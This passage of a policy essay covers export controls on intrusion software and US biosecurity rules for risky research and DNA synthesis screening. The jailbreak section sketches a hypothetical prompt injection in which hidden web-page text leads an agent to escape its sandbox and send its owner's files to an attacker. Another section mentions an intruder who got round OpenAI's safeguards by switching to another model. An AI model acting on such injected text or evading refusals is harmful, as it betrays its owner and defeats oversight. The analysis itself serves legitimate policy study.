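Researchers who withhold an automated attack from the public but send it to testers in other countries may also have to consider export law. The main international rules on exporting hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. A company needs a licence from its own government to export a listed item.

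The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and almost every EU country, but not China or Israel. The group cannot bind its members, who each write the control lists into their own law. Members change the lists by consensus, so one government can block a change that all the others want.

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the rules on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with commercial Western software. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it supplied to Libya. Campaigners in Britain wanted controls on programs that let governments read people's messages and watch them through their webcams. In 2013 British and French negotiators persuaded the Wassenaar group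 to list two kinds of surveillance technology: equipment that searches the traffic on a country's main internet connections, and tools for intrusion software. The second listing caused most of the later dispute because security testers use similar tools.

### What the 2013 entry covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines intrusion software by two tests, and a program has to meet both:

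1. Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, which are techniques for running code safely. One such technique is sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the computer.
2. It extracts data from a computer or other networked device, changes data there, or alters the normal course of a running program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

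The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track or recover their devices.

The entry controls systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Suppose a police force buys a spyware package. An officer uses a control panel to send a hidden program to a suspect's phone, where it evades the phone's defences and copies the suspect's messages. The control panel is the listed item, while the hidden program is intrusion software, which its maker can export without a licence under this entry.

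The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists* gives two reasons for this approach. Every instance of intrusion software is different, so a list of them would be hard to write. Taking any infected device abroad, such as a phone with spyware on it, could also become an export violation.

The entry also covers the technical know-how for developing intrusion software, which export law calls "technology". A private document explaining how to turn a flaw into working spyware could need a licence, although the finished spyware would not. Security researchers routinely write and exchange such explanations, and this part of the entry alarmed them most.

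### The American proposal of 2015

The United States first tried to adopt the entry through *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses dual-use exports. The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no exceptions. It named penetration-testing products among the controlled items and counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything that could exploit zero-days or hide deep inside a system, or that supported either ability. It could also ask applicants for the relevant parts of their source code.

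US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. An American security company might therefore have needed a licence before one of its researchers could explain a new exploit to an Indian colleague in the next office.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), they raised three main complaints: the entries described the intended targets badly and covered too much else, the licences would burden legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research. Hinck reports that Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, thought the definition could even cover defensive products, because some of these also hook into other programs and change how those programs run. Human rights and internet freedom groups also opposed the proposal, although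 the controls were meant to serve their cause.

Some of these problems came from the bureau's own choices. The Wassenaar text did not call for it to require licenses for exports to nearly every country or to withdraw existing exceptions for commercial software. But the control on technology was in the text that all the members had agreed to, so the United States could not remove it without departing from the list.

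Researchers soon saw an example of the harm in Japan, which had already adopted the entry. Mobile Pwn2Own was a contest that paid researchers for breaking into phones through previously unknown flaws, which its sponsor then reported to the phones' makers. In September 2015 the sponsor, Hewlett-Packard, withdrew from the contest planned for Tokyo that November, citing the difficulty of obtaining licences in time. The contest returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a new sponsor, before the Wassenaar text had changed, so uncertainty about the rules may have done more to stop the 2015 event than the rules themselves.

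### The 2017 changes and the current US rule

In March 2016 the US Secretary of Commerce, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the list. The other members did not agree even to narrower wording that year. In December 2017 they accepted three main changes, which the US delegation had negotiated with help from security specialists:

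- The 2013 text covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it. The new text replaced these words with "command and control", which excludes many programs that merely interact with intrusion software.
- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information with those who are dealing with an attack.
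- Ordinary software updates that the owner of a system has authorised are exempt.

These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* lists bug bounty organisers, software developers and companies' own security teams as possible recipients. A contest like Pwn2Own would fit the exemptions well, since its sponsor reports the flaws to the products' makers. General exchanges between researchers fit less clearly, because a colleague who is interested in a flaw is not responsible for fixing it. Sharing a list of vulnerable products or a description of how criminals work needs no exemption, because the entry does not cover either.

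The United States adopted the revised entry through an interim rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The rule was first planned to take effect in January 2022 but was delayed until 7 March, according to *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security finalized the rule that May in *Information Security Controls* (2022), with changes in response to public comments.

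Its main difference from the 2015 proposal is a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports without an application. Suppose an American company sells a controlled, unpublished penetration-testing tool that contains no encryption. Under the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the online text of the regulation, the result depends on the customer:

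| Customer | Does ACE cover the sale? |
|---|---|
| A private company in Germany | Yes |
| A bank in China | Yes |
| A private security company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A Chinese government ministry | No |
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
| A customer in any country who the seller has reason to know will use the tool on systems without their owners' permission | No |

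The last row depends on the customer's purpose, which a technical definition cannot capture. The law makes the seller responsible for what it knows about the customer. This works best when the seller negotiates a contract and provides support, because it can then learn what the customer intends.

Many penetration-testing products are outside the new intrusion software entry because they contain encryption, which has its own export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that such a product normally stays in the encryption category as long as its encryption works. A version sold without encryption could fall under the intrusion software entry because of the same attack functions. The 2022 final rule also added a limit on unauthorised attacks to the encryption exception, so sellers could not avoid it by classifying a tool as encryption.

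The bureau expected the rule to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year. It estimated that each would take 29.6 minutes to fill in and that together they would cost $2,520. That figure leaves out legal advice, time spent deciding whether an item needs a licence, and sales lost while the customer waits. The 170 is also uncertain, because 120 of them are shipments in older categories that cover many goods besides hacking tools, and the bureau calculated the other 50 by assuming that 0.03% of shipments in the new categories would need an application.

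The rule was still in force in August 2026, and the text of the licence exception listed no amendment after May 2022. The US definition of intrusion software still matched the Wassenaar one. The Wassenaar members announced changes to the entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and several other goods at their December 2025 meeting, but mentioned none for intrusion software. Their next regular meeting was due in December 2026.

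### Did the controls limit sales to abusive governments?

The best argument for the controls is that they suit the trade that prompted them, the sale of spyware to governments. The sellers have offices, contracts and bank accounts, so a licensing authority can find them. Their customers usually need training and updates after the sale, which gives the authority further chances to intervene. The authority can also refuse a sale before anyone is spied on, without having to prove that the buyer will commit a crime. In 2021 the Department of Commerce said it wanted to ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices", as quoted in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools* (Scheetz, Shane and Nikakhtar, 2021).

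There is little evidence of how many sales the controls have prevented. The EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, yet Hinck observed in 2018 that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued. This shows that listing the tools had not ended the trade, but it does not prove that the controls failed. Some of the sales may have taken place before the controls began, and there might have been more without them.

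Enforcement has had some effect on individual companies. In 2016 the Italian government withdrew the broad export authorisation of Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies, and required separate licences for customers outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. In both cases the authorities used export law to act against sellers, but the cases don't show whether the buyers went without spyware.

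A government can also license a harmful sale. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies the lists through its own law. Its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, NSO Group's phone spyware, which investigators later found on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. The list covered the right kind of product, but the ministry allowed sales that human rights groups would have refused.

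Even good licensing statistics would not be enough to tell how much the controls reduced surveillance, because they would not record what buyers did after a refusal. Suppose member governments refused ten sales to abusive governments in a year, and seven of the buyers found similar software elsewhere. The statistics would show ten refusals, but the controls would have kept the software from only three buyers. The statistics would also omit companies that never applied because they expected to be refused.

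Licensing commercial spyware is still reasonable, because the harm to a targeted dissident can be severe and the rule now places few demands on other sellers. But licensing is a poor model for free software, which involves no contract or invoice and often no identifiable customer.

### Published software is outside the rules

US export rules do not apply to published software. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that this exclusion covers published software and technology related to intrusion software. A program counts as published when its makers have released it to the public without restricting further distribution, for instance by posting it on an open website. The Wassenaar Arrangement similarly excludes software "in the public domain", which can include copyrighted programs, so a permissive licence like DSPy's does not disqualify a program.

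Most open-source attack tools are outside US export control for this reason. An American developer would not need a licence to post on GitHub a program designed to deliver intrusion software, even though a Chinese ministry could download it there. If the developer instead kept the program private and sold the ministry a copy, the sale would need a licence.

The exclusion for published code makes sense as a response to the limits of licensing. A licensing officer needs to know who will receive an item, and someone who posts code on a public site cannot say who will download it. If publication needed a licence, the officer would in effect have to approve everyone in the world as a recipient or refuse publication altogether. The exclusion still seems at odds with the aim of keeping tools away from dangerous users, because it covers the release that reaches the most people.

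The exclusion can also work against cautious release, because it makes immediate publication legally simpler than limited sharing, even though publication is riskier. For example, a researcher who has written a new tool for delivering exploits may want to send it to ten trusted testers in other countries before publishing it. The researcher would have to check whether each transfer fits a licence exception, and could avoid these checks by publishing the tool immediately. ACE would cover the transfer to most testers, so the burden is smaller than it would have been under the 2015 proposal.

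Access controls could have a similar effect. If the maintainers of an attack tool let only approved people download it and forbade them to pass it on, the tool would probably no longer count as published. If they only required a free login that anyone can create, like the one GitHub can require during an attack, the tool would probably still count as published, since the code would be open to the public. Both conclusions are interpretations of the rule, not settled law.

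### Encryption source code and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government could not require permission to publish scientific ideas, whether in English or in code. Dutch scientists later faced a similar demand for an export licence before publishing research on flu viruses.

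A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeal panel ruled for Bernstein by two to one, finding that the licensing system gave officials too much freedom to block publication and lacked adequate safeguards, such as prompt review by a court. The appeal court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the old system had been constitutional.

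The Bernstein decision was withdrawn and binds no court, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a firmer precedent, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court also accepted that what a program does can matter when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

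Under the relaxed rules, people could post encryption source code online without a licence if they emailed the government its location. In 2021 the Department of Commerce dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard encryption. It kept the requirement for non-standard cryptography, which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

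Someone who posts source code for a home-made cipher may have to email the government. No such rule applies to intrusion software, even a framework for breaking into companies. Requiring notice for attack tools would add very little work for developers, but it would also achieve little, because officials can already search GitHub and a notice would not let them stop a download.

If Congress required a licence to publish prompt optimizers or agent frameworks, developers would almost certainly challenge it on First Amendment grounds. The government could argue that it was restricting what the software does, not what the code expresses. That argument would probably be weaker for DSPy, which is mainly useful for harmless work, than for a program built to break into computers. Bernstein and Junger make a challenge credible but do not settle who would win.

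### Is a jailbreak intrusion software?

The rules don't mention AI jailbreaks. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses "jailbreaking" to mean removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. A commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits for that purpose could need a licence, because a phone jailbreak can get past the phone's defences and run outside code. An AI jailbreak may be just a paragraph of English. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether it meets the definition of intrusion software, so the following answers are an interpretation of the text.

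The first difficulty is whether a jailbreak is software. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines a program as a sequence of instructions in a form that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into such a form. A jailbreak written as a paragraph of English is probably not a program, because a model processes it as data, much as a word processor does, but a script that writes and sends thousands of jailbreak attempts clearly is one.

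To meet the definition, such a script would still have to evade a monitoring tool or defeat a protective countermeasure. A provider's filter might count as a monitoring tool because it monitors what a system does, although all the listed examples are conventional security products. A model's training to refuse harmful requests fits less well as a protective countermeasure, because the listed countermeasures make it safer to run code, whereas refusal training affects what a model writes.

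The jailbreak would also have to extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program. If getting an answer from a chatbot counted as extracting data, an ordinary question would pass this test too. A jailbreak also doesn't usually change how the model's program runs, since the same code processes a different input and produces a different answer.

An ordinary jailbreak therefore probably falls outside the definition. An attack on an AI agent could come closer. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page gets past its sandbox and sends its owner's private files to the attacker. This would defeat a listed countermeasure and extract data, but it would still be unclear whether hidden text counts as software when an agent carries it out. A regulator who wanted to cover such attacks would do better to write a new definition than to broaden the one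 from 2013.

### Classifying DSPy, Hermes Agent and HexStrike AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart* breaks the classification into yes-or-no questions. The table applies the main questions and the exclusion for published software to the versions that anyone can download. These answers are also an interpretation, since the bureau does not appear to have ruled on any of the three tools.

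| Question | DSPy | Hermes Agent | HexStrike AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its makers design it to evade monitoring or defeat countermeasures? | No | No | Apparently not, though tools it runs may do so |
| Can it help someone extract data or run outside instructions on a target? | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Is it intrusion software itself? | No | No | Probably not |
| Did its makers specially design it to generate, command or deliver intrusion software? | No | No | Arguably |
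| Is it published? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does exporting it from the US need a licence under this rule? | No | No | No |

The fourth question depends on the phrase "specially designed". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, an item must have properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. The bureau gives the example of a garage door opener, whose radio signal could set off an explosive. The opener lacks the range and advanced encoding of equipment made for that job, so it is not specially designed for explosives.

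DSPy's classification is the most secure of the three. Like the garage door opener, DSPy contains nothing peculiarly responsible for producing intrusion software, since it optimizes for whatever metric the user supplies. If jailbreaks fall outside the definition, using DSPy to find them does not generate intrusion software. Even if a court ruled that the definition covers jailbreaks, DSPy would still be a published, general-purpose tool.

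Hermes Agent comes closer to fitting the entry because it can run commands and take instructions remotely, as it did, almost unmodified, in the Carbonato botnet. But its makers designed it for ordinary tasks and gave it no special ability to avoid detection. US law also releases general-purpose software from control if documents from the time of development show that the developers had no particular controlled use in mind. Nous Research could cite its public release notes and its catalogue of harmless add-ons. The jailbreaking add-on needs a separate classification, and it would probably fall outside the entry for the same reasons as other jailbreaks.

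The entry also covers software "modified" for a controlled purpose. If a criminal rewrote Hermes Agent to manage hidden spyware on many computers, the modified version could be a controlled item. The criminal would be unlikely to apply for a licence, and the original framework would remain uncontrolled.

HexStrike AI is the hardest to classify because its makers built it for security testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the entry covers a penetration-testing tool if its makers specially designed it to launch exploits that meet the definition of intrusion software, but doesn't cover scanners that only find weaknesses. HexStrike combines many tools, so a lawyer could argue either that it is a general coordinator for testing or that it is a delivery system with some scanners attached. The second argument seems stronger for any part of HexStrike that prepares or launches exploits.

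The bureau's guidance adds some confusion by stating that a testing tool is not controlled if it was not designed to avoid detection. Under the definition, software that defeats protective countermeasures can also qualify, so a company that relied on the guidance alone might misclassify a tool.

None of this affects the public version of HexStrike, because published software is excluded. It would affect an American company that added its own exploit-launching module and sold the result privately. The exclusion would not cover the unpublished module, so the company would have to classify it and check each foreign customer. The company might avoid this by running the tool on its own servers in the United States, because the bureau does not treat running penetration-testing software from an American server as an export. Customers abroad would then receive a service, which these rules do not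 control, although the attacks would reach the same targets.

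## Biosecurity: rules for dangerous experiments and for DNA synthesis

US export rules exempt published software, but in 2012 the Dutch government told a scientist he needed an export licence to publish a paper on bird flu. By then biologists had argued for about a decade over research that could help both public health agencies and attackers. Governments have mainly tried to control this research by reviewing risky experiments before they begin and by having DNA manufacturers screen their orders.

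### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of the patients with confirmed infections. In 2011, two teams submitted papers on how it might become able to spread between mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, therefore reviewed the papers.

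In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the experimental details. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board did so because it feared that terrorists could use the details and that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

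The government wanted to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, but it had no working system for this when the board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

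The board explained that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It had also seen new evidence that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and it thought cooperation against pandemics depended on sharing such information freely. NIH director Francis Collins and health secretary Kathleen Sebelius accepted the advice in April. The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* quotes Collins as writing that the information had "clear value". The journals published the papers in May and June.

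The reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong, because the board was judging revised manuscripts, and a third of those voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's. The board could only give advice, and the journals chose to wait for it. The board's first plan depended on a system, which nobody had built, for deciding who needed the results, checking their identities and keeping copies from spreading. Researchers who want to share an attack on AI safeguards only with vetted testers have to do the same work.

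### A licence to publish

The American debate surprised the Dutch government. According to a timeline from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, an export licence seemed to be the only instrument available. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament in a letter of 7 March that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit.

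Fouchier at first refused to apply for the export licence, then did so under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and Erasmus challenged the requirement in court.

EU export rules exempt basic scientific research. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, deciding that the exemption did not cover Fouchier's work because it had a practical aim. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit.

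In mid-2015, less than two years after the 2013 ruling, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled it. The court held that the lower court should not have decided the case, because Erasmus had already applied for the licence and received it. It did not say whether a government may require a licence for publication. The government can therefore no longer rely on the 2013 ruling, but scientists cannot cite the case as establishing a right to publish.

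### Reviewing experiments, 2004 to 2024

The American system of review goes back to 2004, when a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink described seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. The Fink report recommended that scientists and their institutions review such experiments before doing them, but it did not propose a ban. Its proposal for an advisory board led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

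The government introduced its first policy for such research in March 2012, one day before the board announced its reversal on H5N1. Federal agencies had to check the research they funded against two lists, one of 15 pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. A project needed special oversight only if it matched both lists. The policy therefore did not cover an experiment that made an unlisted pathogen resistant to drugs, or a routine vaccine study of a listed one. A companion policy in September 2014 required universities and other funded institutions to set up their own review.

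In October 2014, after several accidents with pathogens at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposed experiments that could create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Only a handful of projects were reviewed under it in the following years.

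In May 2024 the White House combined the rules into a single policy with two categories. The first covered dual-use research on a longer list of pathogens and toxins, and the second covered work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed further government review. Institutions had a year to prepare.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for replacement rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that he also directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

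The White House released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), in July 2026. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes closely resemble the older list of experiments, but the policy covers all biological agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences.

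A project that might fall into the prohibited category goes through four steps:

1. **The researcher's statement.** The lead researcher assesses the proposal and states in writing whether it meets the definition or might do so.
2. **Review at the institution.** A committee of at least five experts assesses the risks and benefits with the researcher. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they also write a plan for keeping the work outside the prohibited category.
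3. **Outside review.** A single board for the whole government advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. **Checks during the work.** The institution reviews the plan at least once a year. If the research may have become prohibited, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

The outside board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declared that their projects raised no concern. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new federal life sciences money for up to five years. These are serious penalties for a university, but they depend on the government's role as a funder:

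| Who does the research? | What does the July 2026 policy require? |
|---|---|
| A project with federal funding | No prohibited research, and outside review of borderline cases |
| A privately funded project at an institution that receives federal life sciences money | The institution must evaluate the work and report dangerous or potentially dangerous research each year |
| An institution without federal funding | Nothing, though the government encourages similar oversight and may consider its absence in later funding decisions |
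| A person working alone without federal funding | Nothing |

Other laws still apply to people outside the policy. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, regulates anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, regardless of who funds the work. According to the 2026 policy, the government would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Too broad, too weak or both

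Microbiologists mostly object that the policy covers too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM, the main American microbiology society, as arguing that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

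The best evidence for these complaints is the list of projects that the 2025 order stopped. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026 and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained that projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, so some researchers faced a wait of about a year and a half before anyone could review their work under the new rules.

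Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules found the wording vague. A reviewer who reads "substantial risk" narrowly could approve a dangerous project, while a cautious university lawyer could read the same words broadly and stop a safe one.

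A regulator of attack software would face the same choice between a list and a test of consequences. A list that named Metasploit and HexStrike AI would be clear but out of date as soon as someone released a new tool. A rule for any software with a substantial risk of helping an attacker would cover new tools, but DSPy's maintainers could not be sure that it didn't apply to DSPy.

Nobody has a good measure of what two decades of these policies have prevented. Pandemics from laboratory accidents are rare enough that several years without one would prove little, and nobody counts the dangerous experiments that scientists decided not to propose. The burden on research is easier to see because the paused projects have names and budgets. The benefits are therefore easy to underrate, but the government also cannot show that they outweigh the burden.

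### Screening DNA orders

Laboratory review depends heavily on researchers reporting their own work accurately. With DNA screening, the supplier does the checking. Biologists often buy synthetic DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Before making and shipping the DNA, a company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

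If a laboratory orders the gene for a fluorescent protein, a common marker in cell biology, the software finds no match and the order ships. The software does flag an order for part of a dangerous toxin's gene, and an employee of the supplier then checks whether the customer works at a real laboratory and has a good reason to need it. The supplier would probably fill a vaccine company's order after some questions, but it would refuse a customer who could not explain the order.

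Companies began screening DNA synthesis orders before governments asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that gene synthesis was a dual-use technology. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software for voluntary use. An industry association later adopted a common protocol for its members. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free screening programs, so even a small supplier can afford the software, though it still has to pay people to examine flagged orders.

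The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening. In April 2024 it issued a framework under which laboratories receiving federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, describes it on the page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the new policy did not appear until 5 November 2026.

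NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that new rules require recipients of federal life sciences money to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen all orders above a short minimum length with a program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers itself instead of relying on their assurances. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH's guidance requires funded researchers to use certified suppliers for DNA by 13 July 2027 and for synthesis machines by 11 October 2027.

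The control point has moved, but the penalties still depend on federal money. A federally funded institution can lose its grants if it buys from an uncertified supplier, while a private company can buy from anyone, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that serve both groups may well screen all their customers, because running two systems could cost more than running one, but the policy does not require them to.

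### Does screening work?

According to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, but he criticises its unclear wording and thinks a determined person could still get around the checks. Gronvall points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She calls screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

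Some evidence suggests that voluntary screening was weak. Before the new policy, Esvelt's group sent disguised orders to a few dozen suppliers, and nearly all of them shipped the DNA. The test measured how suppliers handled a skilled buyer, not how many screened at all, and fewer might have shipped to a careless buyer. NIST's planned tests should eventually give better figures.

Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want it to be hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

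A hypothetical example shows why this uncertainty matters. If 80 of 100 suppliers screened orders and each of these caught 90% of dangerous ones, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which 20 suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them and never be caught. The intruder in Unit 42's report made a similar choice, running Hermes Agent on DeepSeek's model after OpenAI's safeguards had blocked some requests.

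A law for the whole market would remove the easiest of these choices within the United States. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one that covers every supplier, including those with only private customers. Many companies support a mandate, both out of concern for safety and because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks. Hopkins also expects that US rules could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

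Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined the campaign in June 2026 by signing an open letter that asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The letter said that a lack of knowledge has kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, and warned that AI could erode this protection. DNA suppliers, not AI companies, would pay for the screening and record-keeping. The proposal is still sensible as a second barrier, because a DNA supplier can stop an order even if a model has already given the customer harmful advice.

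### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. It is general-purpose equipment, and most owners want it to get DNA faster for ordinary research. But a laboratory with its own machine no longer sends each sequence to a supplier, so nobody outside the laboratory checks what it makes.

Regulators responded by extending screening to DNA synthesis machines. Guidance from 2023, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommended that manufacturers verify their customers and have the machines identify dangerous sequences before making them. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machines. Under the November 2026 policy, a certified machine must not run any job unless a verified screening program has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

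Before the new policy, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that national and international rules for benchtop DNA synthesizers were too weak and that the 2025 order had added uncertainty. The new rules address part of that criticism, but they still do not cover private buyers or the many machines already in laboratories. According to Gronvall, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require it.

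### Laboratory equipment and general-purpose software

Defenders of open software can compare a prompt optimizer to ordinary laboratory equipment. A laboratory in the United States can generally buy pipettes, incubators and small centrifuges without telling the government how it will use them. Export rules cover some equipment, such as large fermenters, but biosecurity policy mostly regulates pathogens, experiments and DNA orders. Regulators can infer as little about someone's purpose from a centrifuge as from DSPy, and a rule for all centrifuges would burden thousands of hospitals to reach very few criminals.

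The July 2026 policy supports this comparison more directly. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once someone proposes to create or modify a dangerous agent based on the computational results. Even a government that wanted to stop high-risk biology therefore chose to regulate the physical work that might follow from the software rather than the software itself. The government also arranged for officials to monitor AI in biology, so the exemption may not be permanent.

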